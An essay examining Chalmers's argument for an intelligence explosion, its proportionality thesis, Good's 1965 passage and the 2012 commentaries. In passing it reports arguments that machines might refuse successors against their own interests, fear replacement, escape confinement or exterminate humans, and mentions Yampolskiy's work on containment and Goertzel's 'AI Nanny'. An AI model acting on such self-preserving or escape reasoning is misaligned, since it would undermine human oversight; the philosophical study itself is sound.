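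His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He accepts that the argument could fail if evolution needed extraordinary luck or a history too complex to repeat. In 2012, replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers reduced the evolutionary argument to a "secondary role". One reason was that intelligent beings will find that evolution succeeded in their case however rarely it succeeds, so our existence may be weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat. The case for the equivalence premise then rests mainly on emulation.

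That makes the extension premise harder to support. Chalmers argues for it using the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If someone produces AI by an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend the method and get AI+. He thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem to qualify, since people nearly always find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. He says brain emulation doesn't qualify either, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain.

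Brain emulation, the method that best supports the equivalence premise, does not support the extension premise. Chalmers recognized this but argued that emulation should help researchers find an extendible method. Emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large groups, people could modify them, and experiments on them could teach researchers how thinking works. He also thought that if AI was possible at all, learning or evolution should be able to produce it. Both claims are plausible, but he needs them as extra assumptions.

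The definitions also leave a smaller gap, because AI need only match an average person, while AI+ has to exceed the most intelligent. A slightly improved method might yield a system more intelligent than the first AI but less intelligent than a good physicist. To reach AI+, the improvements have to carry the system across the whole upper half of the human range. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that "small finite extendibility is enough" for this step, which is true only if that range is narrow compared with the gain from a typical round of improvements.

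An opponent could deny the extension premise by arguing that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, that there is no easy way to get from systems like us to more intelligent ones, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our level. Chalmers found none of these very likely, and the last would be a remarkable coincidence.

Chalmers also describes a route to AI+ that starts with people. Drugs, surgery, genetic changes, education or implants might make human brains more intelligent than any today. He stipulates that the human baseline stays at its present level and that a brain with nonbiological parts counts as artificial, so someone with a good enough implant would be an AI+. He expects this route to be at most the first stage of an explosion, because living tissue limits the speed of thought. In Good's passage, only machines do the designing once the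 first ultraintelligent machine exists, whereas Chalmers's version can also include the people with brain-computer interfaces whom Yudkowsky had described in 2007.

### The induction

Chalmers calls the case for the amplification premise "essentially the argument from I.J. Good". He restates it as a proof by induction, which shows that a sequence starts and that every member leads to the next.

Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. The creator may be human. Let δ be the amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. Each later system, AI₂, AI₃ and so on, is by definition a system that the one before it created and that exceeds its creator by at least δ. The argument is then:

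1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above zero, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, AIₙ₊₁ will exist.
3. If the whole sequence exists, it includes AI++.
4. So if there is AI+ then, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Line 2 needs the most support. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, so Chalmers assumes that it can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ can create. Since AI₀ created AI₁, AI₁ can create something at least δ more intelligent than itself, and absent defeaters it will. That system is AI₂, and the same reasoning leads to AI₃. When Chalmers repaired Good's argument in his introduction, he used this reasoning without δ, which shows that each machine is better than the last, but not by how much. Adding δ ensures that each improvement is at least a fixed size.

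The assumption in the middle of that paragraph is the proportionality thesis. Chalmers calls it the "most crucial assumption in the argument" and defines it as the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In 2012 he stated more concretely that, among systems of a certain class, a gain of δ in intelligence yields a gain of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

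A numerical example shows how much depends on it. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundredfold. Suppose that AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human creators. If the thesis holds, each generation is again 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. If it fails in the way Chalmers describes under the name of diminishing returns, the gains might be 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Intelligence as a multiple of the human level then develops like this:

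| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.72 | 1.21 |

With steady gains of 10 per cent, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times the human level, and it passes 100 times that level at the 49th generation. In Chalmers's notation the number of generations needed is log_δ 100, which is about 48.3 for δ = 1.1. If each gain is half the one before, the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.214, so the machines keep improving but never exceed the human level by more than about 21 per cent.

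Whether the gain in each generation stays steady matters much more than how large it is. Intelligence increases a hundredfold in 463 generations if it grows by 1 per cent each time, and in seven if it doubles each time.

Some cases fall between the two columns. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent, and later gains are a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on. Intelligence then grows without limit, but takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach a hundred times the human level. Chalmers therefore needs improvements that stay large for long enough to reach AI++ within decades, which he can't establish just by showing that machines could improve without limit.

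The generations must also be short, averaging just over seven months at most if 49 are to fit into thirty years. Chalmers supports "soon after" with a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. Like Yudkowsky's figure for a mind running a million times faster than ours, this premise covers only the time spent thinking.

Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for some type of system, φ, such that people can build an AI+ of type φ and each system of that type can build a better one of the same type. The process also only has to work for a limited number of steps, say 100, provided that they add up to superintelligence. An objector therefore has to show that the gains must run out before AI++, not just that they must run out eventually.

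Chalmers's positive evidence for the thesis is thin. He thinks that a 10 per cent gain in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10 per cent. He gives the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was, he says, only a relatively small step above an average person's, but enough to design a computer when the average person would design nothing of importance. This suggests that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people make. But the computers of Turing's day were far less intelligent than Turing and designed nothing, so the example can't show that a slight gain in a designer's ability leads to a similar gain in the designers it produces.

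Chalmers seems to have known that the proportionality thesis was the part of his argument that needed work. In his 2012 reply, he wrote that it was a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis, and that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

### Measuring intelligence

Everything so far assumes that intelligence is a single quantity with a scale. Even if it is, whether there is an explosion can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose that five successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test, so that intelligence doubles each time. If we convert each score *x* to 1 − 1/*x*, the same machines score 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. Their order is the same, but each gain is half the one before and no machine can ever score 1, so there is no explosion on the converted scale.

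Chalmers raises this problem himself, with a logarithmic scale as his example. He says that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones for "AI++" to mean what it seems to mean. This excludes obvious tricks like the conversion above, but it isn't enough for his argument, because people's intuitions are mostly about rank. Most of us can say that one colleague is cleverer than another, but few would know what it means to say she is 10 per cent cleverer.

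Another objection is that no single property can be called "intelligence", or that whatever IQ tests measure in people has no counterpart in machines. Chalmers answers with a second version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with a cognitive capacity G that amplifies itself and a capacity H that people care about. For example, G might be the ability to write programs and H some kind of reasoning.

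For any system *x*, let G(*x*) be its level of the capacity, and let G′(*x*) be the highest level in any system that *x* could create. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, relative to humans, if humans can create a system with more of G than they have, and if an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′ in every system that descends from that one through a series of ever better creations.

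Suppose that people score 100 for programming and can create a system that scores 110, so that G(humans) = 100 and G′(humans) = 110. The new system's score is 1.1 times theirs, so its G′ must also be at least 1.1 times theirs, or 121. It can therefore create a system that scores 121, which can create one that scores at least 133.1, and so on.

H then has to rise with G, but it can rise more slowly. Chalmers requires only that H reach any given level once G is high enough. If programming ability grows by 10 per cent a generation and must increase a thousandfold for reasoning to increase a hundredfold, that increase in reasoning takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would take if both grew at the same rate.

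Chalmers further weakens the link between G and H by requiring only that G correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. In his example, happiness, there is little reason to think that a better designer will be happier, but it might well be better at designing happy systems. He says that it would also have to choose to do so.

This version drops the assumption that general intelligence exists and gives critics something more definite to test. Pigliucci had heard a sketch of it in 2009 and complained on Rationally Speaking that both G and its relation to other capacities were unspecified, but the paper specifies both. The argument still relies on the proportionality thesis, since it requires G′ to grow at least in proportion to G. It therefore still has the problem of scale, because proportions depend on how one assigns the numbers. A capacity like programming may be easier to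 measure than intelligence, though it isn't obvious what would make one program 10 per cent better at programming than another.

### Obstacles

Chalmers sums up his analysis in a slogan: "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". In his fourth section he goes through how each of the three could be missing, and he doesn't claim a knockdown argument against any of these possibilities.

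Chalmers uses the term "structural obstacle" for the case where no interesting capacity amplifies itself. He considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind. Another possibility is that humans are close to the greatest intelligence that physics allows, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. A third is that greater intelligence is possible but humans are not clever enough to start the process. He answers this with his earlier arguments for AI and AI+, so the reply depends on the strength of those arguments.

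Chalmers also considers the worry that a series of small improvements might end at a local peak, a design that no small change would improve although much better designs exist elsewhere. He answers that minds can vary in so many ways that a path upwards will probably exist. He adds that a designer, unlike evolution, can see a promising design some distance away and jump to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". The answer is reasonable, but it assumes that a designer can recognise a much better mind before building it.

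Correlation obstacles arise if some capacity explodes but the capacities people care about don't increase with it. For example, programming ability might soar while the ability to solve social problems or wage war stays the same. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely such capacities are correlated, but he suspects the correlation will be strong enough to make any explosion interesting.

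Chalmers also calls the defeaters manifestation obstacles. Resources could run short, as they do in most feedback loops in nature, although he expects enough energy for many generations of AI+. People might decide against building AI or prevent others from building it. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then build AI first.

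The machines could also decline to create successors. Good had met this objection by supposing that a machine afraid of being replaced would improve itself instead. Chalmers allows that AI+ systems might not want successors, either because people designed them that way or because they can see that successors would be against their interests. Someone might reply that a single AI+ with a strong wish to create better ones would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that system comes first, but existing AI+ systems may be able to stop one that comes later.

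The phrase "absent defeaters" applies to every generation, so the risk of failure accumulates. If each of 49 generations had an independent 2 per cent chance of meeting a defeater that ended the process, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 37 per cent. One can therefore accept the whole argument and still think that superintelligence will probably never arrive.

Chalmers thought that defeaters were a more serious obstacle than any lack of capacity, and that the most likely defeaters were motivational. Thorstad, a later critic of the singularity hypothesis, fairly names Chalmers among the philosophers who have defended it at length. But Chalmers claimed in the paper only to have made a prima facie case, strong enough that people should take the hypothesis very seriously.

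### Where the logic departs from Good's

The amplification premise is further from Good's argument than "essentially" suggests. Good's ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual work, whereas Chalmers's AI₁ need only be more intelligent than the smartest human by any margin. On Chalmers's scale, Good's machine is already well above AI+ and may be close to AI++. Good's explosion therefore begins near the point where Chalmers's argument ends, and most of the 49 generations in the example above come before Good's machine.

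Good's machine was, by definition, a superb designer of machines. Chalmers starts lower, with an AI+, which is only more intelligent than humans on some overall measure. A machine might score high on such a measure and still be a mediocre engineer, and Chalmers lists this among the ways in which the proportionality thesis could fail. His argument therefore needs evidence that an AI+ would be good at designing machines.

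Chalmers also notes that the process could in principle begin with a system far less intelligent than a human, as long as it could improve itself or design something better. This is close to Yudkowsky's version and to Good's "good enough" machine of 1959. Chalmers does not think it obvious that any such system would exist, and he builds his main argument on the human case.

Good also never argued that each ultraintelligent machine would be able to improve on the last. He clearly had a series in mind, since he wrote in his introduction that all later machines would be the work of ultraintelligent ones. Chalmers supplies the missing argument in line 2, which depends on the proportionality thesis.

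A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered an argument that shows why the thesis matters. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers reported this in 2012 as an analogue, or perhaps a parody, of Good's argument. He doubted that anyone could train the first superteacher. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, since the capacity of the human brain probably sets a limit. An advocate of the intelligence explosion can reply that machines don't have that limit, but this reply relies on facts about brains and machines that Good's wording doesn't include.

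Chalmers treats speed separately from intelligence and stipulates that a machine that merely runs faster is no more intelligent. In the passage, Good does not distinguish between surpassing people by thinking better and by thinking faster. Elsewhere in the paper, Good guessed that computers would be about a million times faster than the brain, measured in pulses, and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would still have to do many things in parallel. So he did not think speed would be enough to build one, but he did not separately explain how speed would affect the explosion.

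Separating speed from intelligence makes it clearer that faster chips alone can't satisfy the proportionality thesis. It also gives Chalmers a fallback. If returns to intelligence diminish, he says, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. In 2012 he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and he thought it would be many levels beyond us, perhaps as far as a human is beyond a dog. He also conceded that the boundary between speed and intelligence was hard to draw, and suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and stipulating which of them counts as greater intelligence.

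Finally, Chalmers was less certain than Good. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers made both steps conditional by attaching "absent defeaters" to every premise, and he listed for his opponents places where the argument might fail. His own view was that a singularity is "certainly not out of the question".

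## Objections and replies in the philosophy literature of 2012

Chalmers had invited his opponents to pick a premise and deny it, and in 2012 some of them did so in two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The guest editor, Awret (2012), recalls in his *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on the plan at a party in 2010, at the end of a consciousness conference in Tucson where Chalmers had lectured on the singularity. Awret asked philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others for commentaries. Thirteen appeared in the first issue and thirteen more followed. Chalmers responded later that year in a 27-page reply.

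By Chalmers's count, the 28 authors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and two writers. Only one of them, Carl Shulman, worked for the Singularity Institute, though Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil had spoken at its Summits. Chalmers judged about four of the commentaries toَ treat a singularity as likely, eleven to be sympathetic, three mildly sceptical and seven wholly sceptical. About twelve dealt mainly with whether there would be a singularity, or any human-level AI. The rest covered questions such as how to control the machines, whether they would be conscious, and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer.

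Good's step from cleverer machines to an explosion received much less attention than these numbers suggest. Going by Awret's and Chalmers's summaries, only four commentators argued against it: Drew McDermott, Igor Aleksander, Selmer Bringsjord and Francis Heylighen. Two others defended the conclusion with their own arguments. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics require the universe to collapse in a way that only artificial intelligence could bring about. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought his Gödel machines, programs designed to rewrite themselves, were already well on the way to an explosion. This self-rewriting is close to Yudkowsky's mechanism. Chalmers noted that nobody had come near to building the machines the theory described.

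Several of the other sceptics doubted that people would build human-level AI at all. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers replied with estimates that he admitted were rough. He thought that people should be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, that another century should cover the rest of the brain's relevant structure, and that a third would be enough for a body and surroundings. This dispute does not affect Good's passage, which describes only what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine.

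McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also thought that people had more important things to discuss, such as environmental catastrophe or dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, and that millions of others could still think about the environment.

### The Springer volume

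The other collection of 2012 was *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues and published by Springer. In the book, they complained that accounts of the singularity disagreed even about what it was. They sent prospective authors fifteen questions, including one about the necessary and sufficient conditions for an intelligence explosion and its likelihood. Nineteen essays followed the editors' overview, many with a short response by another author. Members of the Singularity Institute wrote or co-wrote three of the nineteen, so the Institute had a larger part here than in the journal.

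The editors credited Good with the intelligence explosion, but they accepted essays on any hypothesis that combined acceleration with a sharp break in history. The main argument they presented was Kurzweil's rather than Good's. It held that technological progress has long been accelerating, will probably keep accelerating for some decades, and will transform human life as a result. The sceptics in the book mostly attacked this argument. Theodore Modis, for instance, argued that technological progress always levels off after a period of apparent acceleration. Even if he is right about every past trend, this doesn't undermine Good's argument, because Good didn't extrapolate from past trends.

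In the book, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Institute defended Good's step with a positive case for an explosion, and Richard Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defended it by answering a series of objections. But the defenders started from a less capable machine than Good had in 1965. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 web version of their chapter published by IEET, Loosemore and Goertzel took Good's point to be that a human-level machine would probably soon become much more than human. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in an abstract titled *The Intelligence Explosion*, likewise used Good's phrase for a chain of events that starts with human-comparable AI. Good had described something like this in 1962, but the machine in his 1965 passage is far above every human from the start.

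### Extendible methods and P = NP

McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected to the step from human-level AI to AI+. Chalmers had argued that people would probably create AI by an extendible method, one that they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012) claimed in a note, *Theorem (informal statement)*, that no such methods exist unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can *check* that quickly. Suppose a salesman wants a round trip through 20 cities that is shorter than some given length. Anyone can check a proposed trip by adding up 20 distances. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, and nobody knows a method that finds a short enough one and stays fast as the number of cities grows. This problem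 is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

McDermott's version of an extendible method produces a better program at each step. Each program must solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size grows with each step. Anyone with such a method could solve a large problem by improving the program until it could handle problems of that size. If the improvements were also quick, P would equal NP.

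Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP but thought this didn't matter, because an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. This seems right, since people can't quickly solve every large NP-complete problem either. A program could plan routes, prove theorems and design chips far better than any person and still be slow on the hardest cases. Muehlhauser posted their answer in *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, and reported that McDermott had accepted it.

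Later experience supports them. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the computing theory blog Computational Complexity, still treated the formal question as open. It also credited AI and other advances in computing with delivering most of the benefits people had hoped for from P = NP.

A reader of the LessWrong thread pointed out that McDermott had made other objections, including that Chalmers hadn't shown any existing method to be extendible *enough*. Muehlhauser agreed that his paragraph didn't deal with everything and referred the reader to Chalmers's forthcoming reply. Because of a misunderstanding between McDermott and the editors, the journal had printed a faulty draft of his commentary. According to Awret's summary, McDermott doubted that programming, machine learning or artificial evolution would be extendible, and thought hardware breakthroughs were too irregular to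 count on.

Chalmers replied that he needed only a little extendibility, enough to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, so his argument for the next step didn't depend on extending the old method. This makes the later stages easier to defend, but the first method still has to get from an average person's level to beyond the most intelligent person's, a point Good's machine has already passed.

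McDermott had a simpler objection that does apply to Good. He called Chalmers's argument unsound because a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out such a series, since each system must exceed its predecessor by at least a fixed minimum, δ. He was right about the definitions, but they don't show that machines would produce a sequence that meets them. Good's passage sets no minimum, so its reasoning doesn't rule out gains that shrink towards zero. Human intelligence would still be far behind, but only because Good defined the first machine as far ahead of it.

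### Ordinary growth and ordinary conflicts

Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was true but not very interesting. He argued in his commentary that human civilisation would reach superintelligence within a few centuries just by growing as it had in the past. Foragers doubled in number about every 100,000 years and farmers about every thousand, while the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen. Farming grew about 100 times as fast as foraging, and industry nearly 70 times as fast as farming. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to two or three months, and Hanson thought it might well begin within a century or so.

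Chalmers objected that Hanson had ignored the time limit. IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect). Another 300 years of this would add 90 points, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Chalmers thought economic and cultural growth was more powerful, but he saw little reason to expect it to produce an increase like that from mouse to human within centuries. He said Hanson had given no argument for such a speed-up.

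That seems too harsh, since Hanson's argument was the series of past jumps. He may not need another jump. He thought that for many mental tasks civilisation was as far beyond the people of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. On his figures, human capacity has doubled at least twelve times since then: about once among foragers, nearly five times among farmers and nearly seven times in the past century. At the present rate, another twelve doublings would take 180 years. His measure is the weak point, because a population of foragers that doubles can gather twice as much food without being any more intelligent. Hanson was measuring what a whole civilisation can do, whereas Chalmers was mainly concerned with the intelligence of individual systems.

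Even if Hanson was right, Good's step would still hold. Good described a process in which machines design machines. Chalmers's conclusion specifies a level of intelligence and a rough date, so someone could say that another process would reach that level by then anyway.

Hanson also regarded the dangers as familiar, since older generations have always lived with younger ones that become more capable and hold different values. People handle this partly by saving for retirement, and he suggested extending the idea through strictly enforced contracts, under which older generations would pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer AI+ systems, or that the systems would have much reason to respect human law, and he pointed to what has happened when one society invaded another. He thought even Hanson's solution would require people to give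 the machines suitable values first.

In the Springer volume, Hanson made the same case against Muehlhauser and Salamon. He repeated their chapter's warning that an AI might destroy humans incidentally unless someone programmed it to preserve what humans value, but replaced "AI" with "descendants". Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until designers knew how to give an AI stable and desirable goals. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism" because it would mean controlling every team that might build an AI with other values, but he admitted that it belonged among the options.

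The obvious reply to Hanson is that machines could drive humans extinct. A reader of *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, an online reprint of Hanson's response, observed that people often have different values from their ancestors but rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate them. The person who posted the reprint added that someone could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, but it would still be unwise to treat it like a child. Hanson had conceded in the journal that a new generation might, in the extreme, exterminate an old one. He argued that this seldom happens partly because natural selection has given people sympathy for their vulnerable relatives. An emulated human brain might inherit that sympathy, but other machines would need a substitute, which is roughly what Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to build.

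All this concerns Good's final condition, that the machine be docile, which Awret leaves out when he quotes Good in his introduction. Two other commentators worked on the same problem. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy analysed how to stop a confined AI from escaping. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch for attempts to build anything more intelligent and prevent them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so that a more intelligent AI would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready.

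### Speed from inside and outside

Awret reports that Marcus Hutter, another AI researcher, argued for a speed explosion but thought that talk of an intelligence explosion required a better definition of intelligence. Hutter imagined a society of superintelligent systems interacting in a virtual world, and considered what its members and outside observers would each see.

Suppose such a world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster. The inhabitants would think the same thoughts in the same order, and their clocks would speed up too, so they would notice nothing unless they looked outside. The outside world would seem to have slowed down, and a human remark lasting five seconds would take 83 minutes by their clocks. Hutter compared entering a singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller can cross the point of no return without noticing.

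A year of that society's history passes in under nine hours for people outside it, yet they may not notice anything remarkable happening. Advanced systems might compress their information as far as possible, and fully compressed information looks like random noise because any remaining pattern would allow further compression.

Whether progress accelerates also depends on the observer in Chalmers's own example of a speed explosion. For his AI designers, processor speed doubles at equal intervals, and the doublings come faster only by the calendar of someone outside.

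Chalmers was more inclined than Hutter to think that both insiders and outsiders would notice something. He thought insiders would probably be able to compare themselves with some processes that had not sped up, and that better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. Outsiders would probably see effects on their own world, possibly sudden death, but he agreed that they were unlikely to observe the whole process.

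Hutter's distinction matters for Good's passage, which doesn't separate thinking faster from thinking better. A machine that was only faster might design in a week what would take a human team a century, but it might never produce anything the team couldn't eventually have produced.

### What counts as intelligence

The philosopher Bringsjord tried to show that the explosion was impossible in principle. Even with unlimited time and memory, an ordinary computer cannot solve certain problems, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that such a computer can never create a machine that solves these problems, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++.

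Chalmers replied that intelligence doesn't depend on this distinction. If humans are machines of the ordinary kind, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think people are near the top of it. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an AI might instruct people or robots to build a device that uses them. Chalmers saw little reason to believe Bringsjord's further claim that humans already belong to the more powerful kind, but if they do, engineers might be able to exploit the natural processes responsible.

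The reply also works for Good, whose argument requires only "better machines". One machine can be much better than another without belonging to a different class. Bringsjord's claim about humans, if true, would be a more serious objection to Good, because an ordinary computer could then never surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, and the first ultraintelligent machine would have to be a different kind of machine.

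Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, and that a huge increase in that would be important enough. This reply is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of scale, because people can care about a quality that has no units.

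Three other sceptics thought that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought it would lack understanding, Heylighen a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that designers could supply a body and a culture, and that anyone who equates intelligence with understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout his argument. This substitution doesn't weaken the steps that rely on copying a brain. But the last step then requires that a system with more understanding be correspondingly better at creating systems with more understanding, which is the proportionality thesis restated.

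### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers was disappointed that nobody had concentrated on this thesis, but one commentator, Aleksander, seems to have come close. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that designing an AI that can design machines as well as we can is much harder than Chalmers imagined, and that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. The second claim contradicts the thesis. It also challenges Good's argument for an explosion, which requires machines to keep getting better at design.

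Chalmers replied to a different part of Aleksander's case, the claim that people can't design anything more intelligent than themselves without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. He thought people could emulate a brain without much theory and then learn how it works by experimenting on the copy. He also argued that machine learning and artificial evolution might not resemble human thought. These are reasonable answers about self-knowledge, but they don't address diminishing returns.

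Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, suggested another reason why the gains might shrink. An AI without values of its own would lack something it needed to keep improving, so the explosion would slow and converge on a limit. Chalmers found this intriguing. But Heylighen's only reason for thinking an AI would lack values was that values need a rich environment, and Chalmers answered that an AI could have one.

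Chalmers's 2012 restatement of the thesis was narrower than the original. In 2010 he first applied the thesis to every increase in intelligence, and only later in the paper limited it to some type of system. The 2012 version covers only systems of a certain class from the start, so human teachers who fail to meet its condition do not refute it. However, every machine in the sequence then has to belong to that class.

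The new wording also makes it less clear how fast the explosion would happen. Chalmers had earlier suggested treating δ as a ratio, but in the reply he called it a difference. If people score 100 and each generation adds 10 points, reaching a hundred times the human level takes 990 generations, compared with 49 if each generation adds 10 per cent. To fit 990 generations into thirty years, each would have to take about eleven days.

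Chalmers defended the thesis mostly by referring to his earlier arguments that small differences in design ability produce much larger differences in what people design, and that a designer can leap to a distant improvement. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was even possible, but he thought it very unlikely that evolution had come close to the limits of intelligence. If so, intelligence far above the human level is possible, but that is much weaker evidence that each machine could make as large an improvement as the one before it.

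If the thesis failed, Chalmers's fallback was to run AI+ systems very fast and in large numbers. McDermott had allowed that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems, so by Chalmers's reckoning he had already conceded most of what mattered. But Good described machines that design better machines, which a large population of fast copies would not have to do.

Ten years later, the thesis got the scrutiny Chalmers had wanted. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argued that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and took Chalmers's paper as one of the main defences to answer.

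## The Singularity Institute's explainers and histories, 2010 to 2012

People close to the Singularity Institute quickly saw a use for Chalmers's 2010 paper. A contributor to the discussion site LessWrong summarized it and noted that anyone writing about the singularity could now cite a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind. Several commenters had doubts about Chalmers because they rejected his famous argument that zombies, beings physically identical to people but without consciousness, are possible. One commenter replied that academics might not think he was wrong, and that support from more than one side was good news.

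The summary oversimplified the argument. Its version of the last premise was that an AI+ would be better than people at designing intelligent machines, "could thus improve its own intelligence", and would do so repeatedly in a rapid explosion. The writer credited this idea to Good, although Good had described a machine that designs other machines. The writer also left out the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers had called his most crucial assumption. Defeaters were described as catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, whereas Chalmers had thought the most likely defeaters were motivational.

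Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director in 2011, wanted to defend Chalmers's argument in more detail than Chalmers had. He planned a philosophical book called *Ethics and Superintelligence* and posted part of it on LessWrong as *BOOK DRAFT*. Before introducing Good, he cited the novelist Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would become our superiors, and Turing, who in 1951 expected them to take control. Good then gave one of the first serious arguments that this was likely, and Chalmers put the argument into numbered premises. But Good's passage predicts only that machines will leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser used it in an argument about who would be in charge, but he ended his quotation before the final condition, which is the only clause about control.

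Muehlhauser also tightened Chalmers's time limits. Chalmers had allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. Muehlhauser allowed 150 years for AI, two decades for each of the next two steps, and two centuries for the whole. The three steps add up to 190 years, which fits within the two centuries, but the shorter limits make the claim more likely to be false. With gains of 10 per cent a generation, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold increase would have to average less than five months each to fit into two decades. A reader asked where the 150 and 200 years came from, and whether they were just long enough to sound conservative.

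Muehlhauser worried less than Chalmers that people would decide not to build AI. He thought human curiosity, and the power that AI would give its makers, made a lasting loss of interest unlikely. He took more seriously the chance that someone would actively prevent AI from being built. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already argued for preventing it, because badly designed early AIs might suffer horribly and be unable to tell anyone. Muehlhauser replied that humanity had kept building ever more powerful nuclear weapons even after using them.

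Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) began the Institute's own briefing, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with Good, who they said had proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. This again credited Good with Yudkowsky's mechanism. The references include Good's 1965 paper but not Chalmers's paper, even in the copy that the Institute reissued under its new name. So the Institute already had its own argument linking Good's idea to the dangers of AI, and Chalmers added academic respectability and a more careful argument.

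Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged diminishing returns. They wrote that each improvement would make AIs better at finding others, but the easiest would come first. They still expected fast progress. Most AI researchers thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. Yudkowsky and colleagues also thought that humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, were possibly the dumbest that could, though this is little evidence of how quickly improvements become harder to find.

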